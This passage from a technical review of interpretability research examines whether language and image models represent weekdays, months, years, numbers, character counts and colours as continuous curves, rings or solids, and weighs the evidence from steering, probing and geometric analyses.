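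Both sets of experiments can be right. The network may identify the starting day from a position on the ring at that day's token, and later layers may then treat the day as a number. On this reading, the network uses the ring but does not calculate by turning it, at least in Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht and colleagues tested only one model and only questions that count forwards, and they did not work out how the network converts a sum back into a day.

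### Smooth steering near the output

The strongest claim of continuity rests on the ring that reappears at the final token. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied this ring at layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model 49 questions about days of the week and averaged the activations for each correct answer. They then reduced the seven averages to 64 principal components and joined them in a loop with a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces.

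They made a matching curve from the model's outputs, each a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other continuations combined. They took the square roots of the probabilities, which turns a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions into ordinary distance. Then they drew another spline through the seven average outputs. The outputs also formed a ring, because the model gave most of the probability to the right day and much of the rest to its neighbours.

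Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99. Straight-line distances between activations had a correlation of 0.89 with distances along the output curve. The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because any two closed curves that pass through seven evenly spaced points in the same order will have nearly proportional distances. The researchers added points between the averages before calculating the correlation, but those points came from the splines, not from new activations.

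Steering gives better evidence. For each pair of days, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one average to the other in 50 steps, once along the curve and once in a straight line. Along the curve, probability passed through the intervening days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped from one day to another, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. The outputs' total deviation from the output curve was 0.34 for the curved route and 0.93 for the straight one. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the curved route did better by an average factor of 2.8.

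They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and using an optimiser to find activations that would produce it. The resulting path fitted the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. An R² of 1 would mean that the path lay exactly on the curve. The optimiser started from a straight line, so the bend came from the outputs it had to match.

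The comparison between the two kinds of steering has a flaw. The researchers changed only the 64 principal components when steering along the curve, keeping the rest of each prompt's activation, but replaced the entire activation when steering along the straight line. Some of the damage from straight-line steering may therefore come from erasing other information about the prompt rather than from leaving the curve.

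Even without that flaw, smooth steering at layer 28 would be little evidence about the gaps between days. The few layers after it convert activations fairly directly into scores for the next word, so gradually replacing Tuesday's activation with Wednesday's should change the probability gradually too, whether or not the network ever produces the activations in between.

### Steps when steering starts earlier

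Gupta and colleagues built the same kind of spline but steered much earlier, at layer 2, so that most of the network could respond to the change. They moved the activation for the day's name in everyday sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. They avoided questions about weekdays because these push the model to name one of seven days. Day names take up 74% of the next-word probability in the weekday questions, but only 2% at the end of the everyday sentences.

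As the researchers moved the activation around the ring in equal increments, the later activations and the output changed in steps, barely changing near each day's average and changing quickly between two days. When the same researchers steered at layer 28, the response was much smoother, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. On the weekday questions from Wurgaft and colleagues, steering the day's name at layer 2 again produced steps.

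Gupta and colleagues calculated the Jacobian, a table of how fast each coordinate at layer 28 changes with each coordinate at layer 2. Its overall size measures how sensitive the network is to small changes at a given point. On a grid covering the ring and the area around it, sensitivity was low in seven regions, one for each day, which extended outwards beyond the ring like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier studies had found that natural activations tend to lie where sensitivity is low, so Gupta and colleagues took the pattern as a sign that only the seven spokes are natural.

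The size of the effect depends heavily on the direction of the change. For movement along the ring, Llama 3.1 8B was 3.71 times as sensitive between the days as at them, and Mistral 7B was 6.68 times as sensitive. For changes in all directions together, the ratios were only 1.12 and 1.30. In GPT-2 XL, the ratio was 1.34 along the ring and 1.01, or almost no difference, overall. We would expect high sensitivity along the ring from a network that sorts its input into seven days, so the weaker overall pattern is poor evidence on its own that activations between the days are unnatural.

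Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the steps come from the output vocabulary, which has separate words for the seven days and none for points between them. They removed the day names from the output and measured the changes again. The pattern shrank substantially, but seven peaks remained, and they also appeared with random sets of other words, so the discrete vocabulary explains only part of the pattern. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't fully understand why regions of low sensitivity form, or whether they reliably mark natural activations.

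The choice of layer 2 may favour separate states as well. So early in the network, an activation still owes much to the token embedding, and there are only seven embeddings for the seven names. If a network builds a continuous representation of time from the surrounding text, it probably does so later. Part of the disagreement with Wurgaft and colleagues is thus about different places in the network:

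| Work | Place in the network | What the activations represent there | Result of the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | name of the starting day, mainly early layers | the day named in the question, on a ring | the answer changes to suit the new starting day |
| Feucht and colleagues | final token, layer 18 | a sum, with no weekday ring found | copying the sum changes the answer |
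| Wurgaft and colleagues | final token, layer 28 | the day in the answer, on a ring | probability moves smoothly from day to day |
| Gupta and colleagues | name of the day, layer 2 | the day named in the sentence, on a ring | later activations change in steps |

### Looking for something between the days

Steering can put an activation anywhere, so a more direct test of continuity is to look for text that produces activations between two days. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases that placed an event very early or very late on each day, and plotted the activations at layer 30. Activations for the early phrases lay closer to the previous day, and those for the late phrases lay closer to the next one. The researchers concluded that the model can map intermediate times to the expected places on the circle.

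Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B but found it was tiny. They combined clock times with each day in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}". Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart around the ring. If position on the ring changed continuously with time, the hours of a single day would spread over roughly 50 degrees, but the largest shift from a day's average was 6.30 degrees. Words unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

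The model does represent the hour, but mostly outside the plane of the weekday ring. The first principal component of the activations separated the hours, while the second and third contained the ring. The plane of the ring contained only 0.2% of the variation among the average activations for different hours.

To test whether the small shift affects the model's predictions, Gupta and colleagues used unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and estimated the hour the model would predict next. They then moved the activation for Wednesday up to halfway towards Thursday or Tuesday. On a continuous ring of time, the halfway point between two days ought to be around midnight. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or 1.2 minutes. Moving the activation the same distance along the direction that separates late from early times, with the component along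 the ring removed, changed the prediction by 1.1 hours in one direction and 1.8 in the other. The method could evidently detect an effect on the hour, so the lack of one along the ring is good evidence against this version of continuity.

Some small networks represent an uncertain belief as a point between the points for certain beliefs, and a weekday ring might also represent uncertainty this way. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", using five degrees of preference between two days. As the preference weakened, most activations stayed near the line from the ring's centre to one of the two days and moved towards the centre. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 of the ring's radius to 0.43, while the typical angle from the nearest day's line hardly changed. Five other wordings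 of the uncertainty produced the same pattern.

Averaging all the activations for an uncertain sentence would have hidden this. If half of them lie near Monday and half near Wednesday, their average points towards Tuesday, even if no activation is there. Gupta and colleagues avoided this error by separating the two clusters before averaging. For adjacent days, the clusters overlapped too much to separate cleanly, so the result is less certain for those pairs.

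Time and uncertainty are only two guesses about what the gaps might contain, so Gupta and colleagues searched more broadly, using 49,678 short passages from web pages, each ending in the name of a day. They used about a third to find the plane of the ring and plotted the rest. At first the gaps looked well populated, because the activations for a single day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 times the radius apart.

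Most of this spread came from the preceding words, which shift the whole ring of seven days without turning it much. The researchers replaced the last word of each passage with each of the other six days, averaged the seven activations, and subtracted that average. The spread fell to 0.23, and seven distinct clusters appeared.

This is the best evidence for seven separate states, because it doesn't depend on the spline or on how low sensitivity is interpreted. But subtracting the average assumes that the shared shift has no effect on later layers, which the experiment did not test. Every passage also ended in the name of a day, so the search could not have found activations for "midweek" or "the night before Thursday", which might lie elsewhere.

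### The shape of the weekday activations

On present evidence, the best model of the days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B is seven clusters in circular order, which topologically are seven separate pieces with no loop. The ring is still useful for summarising which days are neighbours and as a path for steering near the output, but there is little sign that the network uses the positions between days to represent anything.

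Engels and colleagues found that in GPT-2, the first principal component measured the intensity of the representation, and the ring's radius grew with that intensity. They suggest that the whole structure is closer to a cone. Even if activations filled such a cone completely, it would not be a closed surface, because its rim would be open.

If the days are seven separate states instead of a continuous ring, the cone becomes seven spokes. Spokes that met at the centre would form a star, which, like a figure eight, is not a manifold. The activations for uncertain sentences moved inwards but on average stayed well short of the centre, so the experiments don't show whether the spokes meet.

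Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to days of the week and suggest repeating the tests on colour. Days are discrete, so separate states may be more likely for them than for a concept like colour, which has real intermediate values.

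## Months, years, numbers and character counts: circles and open curves

The seven weekdays leave wide gaps around a ring, so it is hard to show that they lie on a continuous curve. Larger families leave smaller gaps. A year has 365 dates, a century has 100 years, and a line of text can be 150 or more characters long. The activations for these families also follow curves. Some of the curves are closed and others have two ends, and a theory based on word statistics predicts which families form each kind.

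### Why months form a circle

The theory starts from word embeddings, a simpler technology than language models. A word-embedding model gives each word one fixed vector, which it learns only from how often words occur near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on an earlier result that such models in effect compress a table with one entry for every pair of words:

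M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

Here P(i, j) is the frequency of words i and j occurring near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate frequencies. The entry is zero if the two words occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they do so more often.

The word vectors can be computed from the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern that assigns one number to each word and keeps its shape when multiplied by the table, changing only in size. Most patterns change shape. The factor by which an eigenvector grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of every word's vector, scaled by the square root of the eigenvalue, so those with the largest eigenvalues dominate a plot.

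Karkada and colleagues assume that the matrix entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so April and June have the same entry as September and November. They prove that the matrix's eigenvectors are then Fourier modes, which are waves around the year with one cycle per year, two cycles, and so on.

For example, suppose each of the four seasons has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each of its two neighbours and 0.2 with the opposite season.

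| Pattern (spring, summer, autumn, winter) | Result of multiplying by the table | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | spring becomes 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 | 2.2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | spring becomes 1 − 0.2 | 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | summer becomes 1 − 0.2 | 0.8 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | spring becomes 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 | 0.2 |

Principal component analysis subtracts the average, which removes the constant pattern. The two patterns with an eigenvalue of 0.8 are the cosine and sine of a wave with one cycle per year. Because their eigenvalues are equal, they spread the seasons equally far in both directions, placing them on a circle at (0.63, 0), (0, 0.63), (−0.63, 0) and (0, −0.63). The alternating pattern raises spring and autumn by 0.22 and lowers summer and winter by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) compares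 this shape to a Pringle. The same shape would explain why Modell's weekday and month loops rise and fall along the third component.

The pair's eigenvalues would also be equal with other similarity values, as long as moving every season one step around the year left the table unchanged, because a wave and its shifted copy must then have the same eigenvalue. But the circle dominates the plot only if similarity falls with distance. If neighbouring seasons had a similarity of 0.2 and opposite seasons 0.5, the alternating pattern would have an eigenvalue of 1.1 and each of the circular pair only 0.5.

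In English Wikipedia, the entries for pairs of months do depend mainly on the interval, and they fall off roughly exponentially. From this fall-off Karkada and colleagues calculated the relative size of each wave:

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where n is the number of cycles per year and σ is the time over which similarity fades, in half-years. The resulting curves closely resemble the ones they plotted for word embeddings and for activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weights language model from Google. The resemblance also holds for word embeddings of all 365 dates, with each date treated as a single word. The theory doesn't get the overall scale right, because it assumes a table with no negative eigenvalues and the real table has about as many negative as positive ones.

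"May" lies off the ring in the word embeddings because it is also a verb. It is off the ring at first in Gemma too, but with a prompt such as "The month of the year is May", its activation moves onto the ring as it passes through the layers. The theory covers only fixed vectors and does not explain this correction.

The months can form a ring even without the statistics that seem to produce it. Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence entry for every pair of months to zero, the value expected if months appeared together only by chance, and built new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a ring in the right order, because their co-occurrence with other words also reflects the time of year. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, while the number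 words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

This makes the month ring hard to dismiss as a quirk of one plot or one model. But word embeddings have the ring too, and they don't calculate anything, so finding it in a language model doesn't show that the model uses it to compute.

### How compression affects the circle

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found a month circle in a different kind of model. They listed which of 10,000 common words occur in each chunk of Wikipedia text, and trained an autoencoder to compress each list into fewer numbers and then rebuild it. When the autoencoder compressed each list to 1,000 numbers, its vectors for the twelve months formed a circle.

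Prieto and colleagues argue that overlap between two concepts' directions can help a network when the concepts occur together, although the usual picture of superposition treats overlap as noise that the network must suppress. If the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap, the presence of "December" in a passage helps the model reconstruct "Christmas". Similar directions also help for months that share seasonal words, so the months form a circle.

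They also trained small autoencoders of different sizes on twelve artificial features, always with the same cyclic correlations. Autoencoders with fewer than six numbers to store the features in arranged them in a circle. Those with six to ten placed them in opposite pairs instead, and those with twelve gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others.

A word-embedding model places related words close together because it is trained to match the similarities between them, whereas an autoencoder with enough capacity doesn't need to, because it is trained only to rebuild its input. Whether a given network forms a ring therefore depends on its training objective and the pressure to compress, as well as on cyclic statistics in the data. Prieto and colleagues found that weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also favours overlapping arrangements, which may be why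 language models have them.

### Sequences with two ends

Years don't repeat, so the table for years has no wrap-around. Consider four stages of life (childhood, youth, middle age and old age) with the same similarities as the seasons at distances 0, 1 and 2, and a similarity of 0.1 between childhood and old age. After subtracting the average, the eigenvalues are 1.06, 0.60 and 0.34. No two are equal, so no circle appears. The first two coordinates are:

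| Stage | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood | −0.64 | 0.39 |
| Youth | −0.34 | −0.39 |
| Middle age | 0.34 | −0.39 |
| Old age | 0.64 | 0.39 |

The first component puts the stages in order, and the second is high at both ends and low in the middle, so a plot of the two is U-shaped. Karkada and colleagues prove the general version for a long, evenly spaced sequence in which similarity falls off exponentially with distance. The components are again waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles, and the curve stays open. Plots of the years 1700 to 2020 in Wikipedia embeddings follow the prediction, except for kinks at the two world wars, which have so many articles that their years don't fit the pattern.

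Statisticians call such an arch a horseshoe. Holmes, Diaconis and Goel (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, study it in multidimensional scaling, a relative of principal component analysis that turns a table of distances into a map. The objection for concept manifolds is that a principal component plot of any smoothly ordered data can show an arch. The plot of the four stages of life has one, even though it was made only from similarities that fade with distance.

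This objection is largely right about years. Their vectors do lie along a bent curve, but we learn little from the bend except that nearby years are similar. Karkada and colleagues mention that the shape of their plot hardly depends on which first and last years they choose. Half the years should therefore still form a full horseshoe, whereas a bend fixed at particular dates would leave only half of one.

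A horseshoe can also look like a ring, because its ends curl inwards. If similarity falls by a factor of about 2.7 over each twentieth of a sequence, the formula for open sequences places the two ends only 28% of the plot's width apart, although their similarity is practically zero. Researchers should therefore compare a curve's ends in the full activation space before calling it closed. The curve of months is closed because December and January are about as similar as any other neighbouring months, but the curve of years is open because 1700 and 2020 are less similar than neighbouring years.

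The years therefore form a curve with two ends, which isn't closed. The months form a closed curve, but not a closed surface.

### Measuring distance along the curve

Modell and colleagues go beyond plots by measuring distances. Their continuous correspondence hypothesis concerns only topology, and it would allow a network to stretch one decade and squash the next. They therefore add a hypothesis about cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. For nearby values of a concept, they suppose that

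cosine similarity = g(d²)

where d is the distance between the two values, such as the number of days between two dates, and g is a smooth function that decreases at zero. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For small d, the straight-line distance is therefore approximately √(−2g′(0)) times d, where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero. A long path is a chain of short steps, so its length along the manifold is the same constant times its length in the concept.

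Because the dates lie on a ring, a straight line between two of them can mislead, unlike a path along the manifold. The straight line from 1 January to 1 July cuts across the ring, but the path around it passes through the dates in between, and its length is proportional to the time elapsed.

Modell and colleagues estimated path lengths by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest route through the links. For dates in OpenAI's text-embedding model, route lengths correlated at 0.97 with the time between dates. For the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2, the activations lay along the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but route lengths were not proportional to the number of years because recent years were too far apart.

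They then measured time on a logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, and the correlation rose to 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, but the topology is the same. Because they introduced this scale after the ordinary one had failed, the 0.99 correlation supports the theory less strongly than a successful prediction would have.

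The method can't show that the curve is free of gaps. Modell and colleagues linked each year's activations to ten neighbours, the smallest number that connected all the points. With fewer links the points split into separate pieces, which could reflect clumps like those of the weekdays or just a few stray points. For the text embeddings, the distances fitted only after they discarded all but the first few principal components. Some of the discarded components also had clear structure, so the ring of dates is only part of the full arrangement.

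### A curve that counts characters

The best evidence that a language model uses a curve comes from predicting line breaks. When text is wrapped at a fixed maximum width, the model must predict when a new line starts, but it has no image of the page and its tokens don't come with their lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, does this. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model usually predicted the line breaks correctly.

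Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations at layer 2 for each number of characters so far in the line, from 1 to 150, and found that the averages followed a twisting curve. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of one but sits in a space of about six dimensions, since six principal components captured 95% of the variation in the averages. A linear probe recovers the character count with an R² of 0.985 even though the curve isn't straight.

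A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinguishable, but a curve can fit them into less space. When there are fewer dimensions than counts, the curve has to ripple, and counts some distance apart become slightly similar again. The researchers reproduced this in a simulation in which each of 100 points attracted its near neighbours and repelled all the others.

Two interventions test whether the model uses the curve. In one, Gurnee and colleagues erased the directions that contain it. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break and hardly changed otherwise. In the other, they used a passage with lines 50 characters wide that stops 42 characters into a line, just before the word "aluminum". The word doesn't fit, so the model normally starts a new line. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average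 for a different count. Doing this only in the six dimensions that contain the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

The model must also compare the count with the width of the earlier lines, which it represents on a second curve. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, make this comparison. Each head uses learned weights to transform the vectors of the current and earlier tokens, and attends to an earlier token when its transformed vector aligns with the current token's. Before this transformation, the vectors for the count and the width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Certain heads twist one curve relative to the other so that the similarity is almost 1 when the count is slightly below the width. These heads then attend strongly to the previous line break, which signals that the edge is near.

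One such head can't measure the remaining space because it responds almost the same way to 5 and 17 characters left. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and their combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter.

The twist also explains why a curve is more useful than a line. If count and width had one dimension each, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing without marking where they match. A linear transformation can slide a curve along itself if the curve consists of sine and cosine pairs, because rotating each pair by the right angle moves every point forward. Most other winding curves don't allow this. The character-count curve is close to such a curve, since sines and cosines explain at most 10% less of its variation than the same number of principal components, which explain as much as possible.

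Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to make the model fail. Some of the heads involved in counting attend to "@@", a marker in records of changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum passage, without changing the line's length, drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

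These results depend on what the model does when the activations change, so an arch in a plot could not explain them. The evidence for continuity is indirect but better than for weekdays. After layer 1, probes for the character count are typically off by five characters, so activations for 42 and 43 characters probably overlap instead of forming separate clumps.

The character-count curve is open. It starts at the first character of a line and stops at 150 because that was the longest line in the data. Gurnee and colleagues compare rippled curves of this kind to the seam of a baseball, and they group the years of the twentieth century with colours and dates. A baseball seam is a closed loop, so the comparison fits dates and hues but not years or character counts. They add that a feature can also vary in strength. This would spread the curve into a fan and the weekday ring into a cone, neither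 of which is a closed surface.

### Mixed results for other ordered quantities

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in three open-weights models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. Their four tasks concerned bracket nesting depth, Python indentation, the position of a cell in a table, and a number's order of magnitude. For each value they averaged the activations, then counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variation among the averages.

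| Quantity | Number of values | Components needed | Best probe score on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 11 | 1 | 53–57% accuracy |
| Table column | 9 | 1 | 98–99.6% accuracy |
| Indentation | 6 | 2–3 | 94–95% accuracy |
| Table row | 15 | 1–4 | 75–82% accuracy |
| Order of magnitude | 9 | 4–5 | R² of 0.54–0.69 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that brackets and table columns have one-dimensional manifolds, order of magnitude has none, and the other quantities have more complicated manifolds. They suggest that the clean cases are those where a model can work out the value from the token itself.

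The number of components is a poor guide to a manifold's dimension, however. The character-count curve needs six components, though a curve is one-dimensional. One dominant component also doesn't show that the points form a line, because a single distant point can produce it. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the average for bracket depth zero points in its own direction, while the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. Table columns are more convincing, because a probe can also predict them accurately in new examples.

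The averages for order of magnitude show no clear progression along the main components, even though a probe can partly recover the value. A network can evidently encode an ordered quantity that linear probes can read without arranging its values in order along a visible curve.

Bassi and Tomar also replaced the three most important components of an activation with those from a token with a different value. For indentation in Gemma-2-2B, this reduced the probe's accuracy from 93% to 43%, while replacing three random directions had no effect. This confirms that the information is concentrated in a few directions. But the probe was applied to the same activations they altered, so its failure doesn't show that the model would have written different code. They acknowledge this limitation, which leaves these curves with much weaker support than the character count.

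### The number helix

Models do represent the values of small numbers in an orderly way. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-J, the first principal component rises roughly in a straight line with the number. The activations also repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The researchers combined both patterns into a formula in which each coordinate of the activation for a number a is a weighted sum of

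a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

This would describe an ordinary helix, like the thread of a screw, if it had only one period. It has four periods and nine terms, and the authors call it a generalised helix.

They tested the helix by running GPT-J on addition problems with the wrong first number, replacing the activation for that number with the helix's value for the right one, and measuring how much the right answer's score rose. The complete activation for the right number raised the score by up to 8.34 points. The helix raised it by 7.21, nine principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so the formula doesn't work merely because it is flexible enough to fit anything. Numbers left out of the fitting also landed in suitable places along the helix.

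This is much stronger evidence than a plot, though it is specific to certain tasks. The helix also did better than the principal components on subtracting 23 and telling odd from even. It did worse on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the activations for numbers must contain something that the formula leaves out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating the helix for one number through an angle set by the other, like the hand of a clock. At the last token, a helix for the sum a + b fits GPT-J's activations better at some layers than 27 principal components do. This is consistent with Feucht's finding that Llama 3.1 8B uses circles of period 2, 5 and 10 for questions about months.

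The number curve is open because its straight part, the first principal component, keeps 0 and 99 far apart. Without that part, the curve would close, with 0 following 99, because all four periods divide 100. Addition hardly depends on the straight part, since the circles alone still raised the right answer's score by 6.83 points. The first component jumps at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently.

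Choosing a number fixes its angle on every circle, so the angles aren't independent. The numbers from 0 to 99 therefore occupy 100 points along a single winding path on the torus formed by combining the circles, and the rest of the torus is empty.

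## Colours, places on Earth and stars: families with two or more dimensions

Weekdays, years and numbers vary in a single respect, so they can form at most a curve. A closed surface needs a family whose members differ in two independent ways. Colours, places on Earth and stars in the night sky all have at least two coordinates. A sphere is the natural model for places and stars, but colours have three coordinates, one more than a surface has.

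### Why colours fill a solid

Hue is the part of a colour that runs from red through yellow, green, blue and purple back to red, so it alone forms a circle. Saturation is how far a colour is from grey, and lightness is how far it is from black. In the widely used HSL system, whose coordinates are these three, the colours fill two cones joined at their bases. Black and white are the two tips, the greys run along the axis between them, and the purest hues form the rim where the cones meet.

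A medium grey can become lighter, redder or yellower, so it has neighbours in three independent directions. The double cone is therefore a solid, like a ball, and not a surface. A sample that leaves out some of the colours can have a different shape:

| Colours in the sample | Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Closed surface? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully saturated hues at one lightness | circle | 1 | no, it is a curve |
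| All hues and saturations at one lightness | disc | 2 | no, it has a rim |
| Fully saturated colours at every lightness, with black and white | sphere | 2 | yes |
| All colours | ball | 3 | no, it is a solid |

The sphere in the third row is the outer surface of the double cone. A researcher who showed a network only the colours on that surface could find a closed surface in its activations, but it would result from her choice of colours. She could check by adding the duller colours. If the network represents the whole solid, their activations will fill the space inside the surface.

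### Colour words and colour codes in language models

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues tested whether models trained only on text arrange colour words the way people see colours. They compared the models with CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distance approximates how different two colours look. For each of 18 common colour words, they averaged the activations over 366 sentences such as "the skirt is red", then checked whether words with similar activations also have similar colours. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the best layers of the language models BERT and ELECTRA scored 0.24 and 0.23. These scores are unlikely to be due to chance, but fastText, a simple word-embedding model, also scored 0.23.

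They also fitted a linear map from the activations to CIELAB coordinates. The fraction of the variation in colour that it explained was 0.76 higher for BERT and 0.78 higher for ELECTRA than when the colours were shuffled. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the activations used were all mixtures of the activations for just 18 words. The data were 330 colour chips named by 51 people, and each chip's "activation" was an average of the activations for the words people had used for it. In a space of about a thousand dimensions, a linear map can usually send 18 vectors to any 18 colours, however the vectors are arranged. The map tends to work for a chip left out of the fitting too, because that chip is a mixture of the same 18 words. That would explain why plain counts of neighbouring words scored 0.70 to 0.72. The gradual transitions between chips also come from the averaging, not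 from the language model.

Bhalla and colleagues used colour codes instead of colour words. They gave Llama 3.1 8B about 900 prompts of the form "The hex code … is for the color" and recorded the last token's activation at layer 19. A hex code specifies the amounts of red, green and blue in six characters, such as FF8000 for orange. Unlike weekdays, colours in this format have intermediate values that can also be given to the model. In the first three principal components, the activations lay along a paraboloid, the shape of a satellite dish, with hue varying around it and lightness varying along the other dimension.

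To test whether the model uses this arrangement, they sorted the colours by hue into five to ten groups and steered from each group's average to the next. The probabilities of words such as "orange" and "green" changed smoothly. However, they steered at layer 19 of 32, and the weekday experiments showed that smooth steering is less informative closer to the output.

A dish has a rim, so topologically it is a disc. If the activations also fill the inside of the dish, they form a solid. Neither is a closed surface. A researcher could distinguish the disc from the solid by estimating the local dimension around a medium grey. A dimension of two would mean that the network has dropped one of the three colour coordinates, and a dimension of three would mean a solid. The estimate would need more than 900 codes, because 900 points spread evenly over all possible codes allow fewer than ten levels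 each of red, green and blue.

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, found much less sign of visual colour. They ran thousands of colour descriptions in several languages through six models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and averaged the activations over the tokens of each description. They compared the similarities between these averages with the similarities between the colours in CIELAB. The match was mostly below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. It tended to be best in the first few layers and was about 80% lower by the last.

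With samples of 122 English descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, at 0.24, before its first layer, where the model has only token embeddings. The match was also three to four times as good for descriptions with a basic colour word ("bright red") as for those without one ("dull teal"). Much of the match may therefore come from the colour words themselves rather than from the model's processing.

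The two results can both be right. Bhalla's prompts differ only in the colour code and end by asking for the colour. The plot shows only the three directions in which the activations vary most. Loyola and colleagues compared whole activations for phrases such as "shark skin", which differ in many ways besides colour. A linear probe can ignore those other differences, and their probe separated warm from cool colours with 96.7% accuracy at layer 6 of Mistral 7B. Both sets of activations contain colour information, but it dominates only when the prompt is about colour.

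Loyola and colleagues also argue, on thin evidence, that a better match with CIELAB predicts better probe accuracy. Only 12.5% of the 120 correlations they computed were statistically significant, when chance would produce about 5%.

### Colour in image models

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX use an autoencoder to compress each picture into a small grid of vectors. The generator works on this grid, and the autoencoder turns the result back into a picture. Arias, Solà and colleagues (2025), in *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models*, passed 300 images of a single uniform colour through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and averaged each grid into one vector. Three principal components captured 99.8% of the variation. The first roughly followed brightness, and hue ran around a circle in the plane of the other two. Stable Diffusion's vectors contain only four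 numbers, so three components are not much of a reduction.

FLUX uses longer vectors, and the colours still occupy three dimensions. Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Color Subspace*, encoded 400 uniform images and found that three components captured 100% of the variation. They model the result as the HSL double cone, in which a colour's saturation is

s = r / (R(1 − |2l − 1|))

where r is its distance from the grey axis, l is its lightness from 0 to 1, and R is the largest distance any colour of that hue can reach. At a lightness of ½, colours can be as far as R from the axis. At ¼ they can be only half as far, and at black and white the distance shrinks to zero.

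The topology of this shape was predictable. The autoencoder has to reproduce each colour, so it can't give two clearly different colours the same vector, and its vectors therefore inherit the topology of the input colours. The experiments add a geometric fact, which is that the solid lies in a flat three-dimensional space and can be described with three directions. Colour in these autoencoders therefore fits the linear representation hypothesis better than it fits the idea of a curved manifold.

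Pach and colleagues describe image models' representation of colours as a solid, although Goodfire, in its overview of the field, cites them for the claim that these models represent colours on "smooth surfaces structured by hue, saturation, and lightness".

The same position in this solid can also stand for different colours at different steps, because FLUX generates a picture gradually, starting from random noise. Pach and colleagues generated 26 pictures of plain coloured walls and found that the vectors began near mid-grey and moved outwards towards their final colours. To read the final colour from an early step, the researchers first had to shift and stretch the vectors to match those at the last step.

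Uniform images show where an autoencoder places colours but not how it stores them alongside edges and textures. In *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five autoencoders, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2, on natural photographs. They added a constant to one coordinate of every vector in the grid and decoded the result. Small changes altered only the picture's colour, while larger ones also distorted its edges and textures. The colour directions are therefore only partly separate from edges and textures, and a colour solid measured on uniform images is a slice through a more complicated set.

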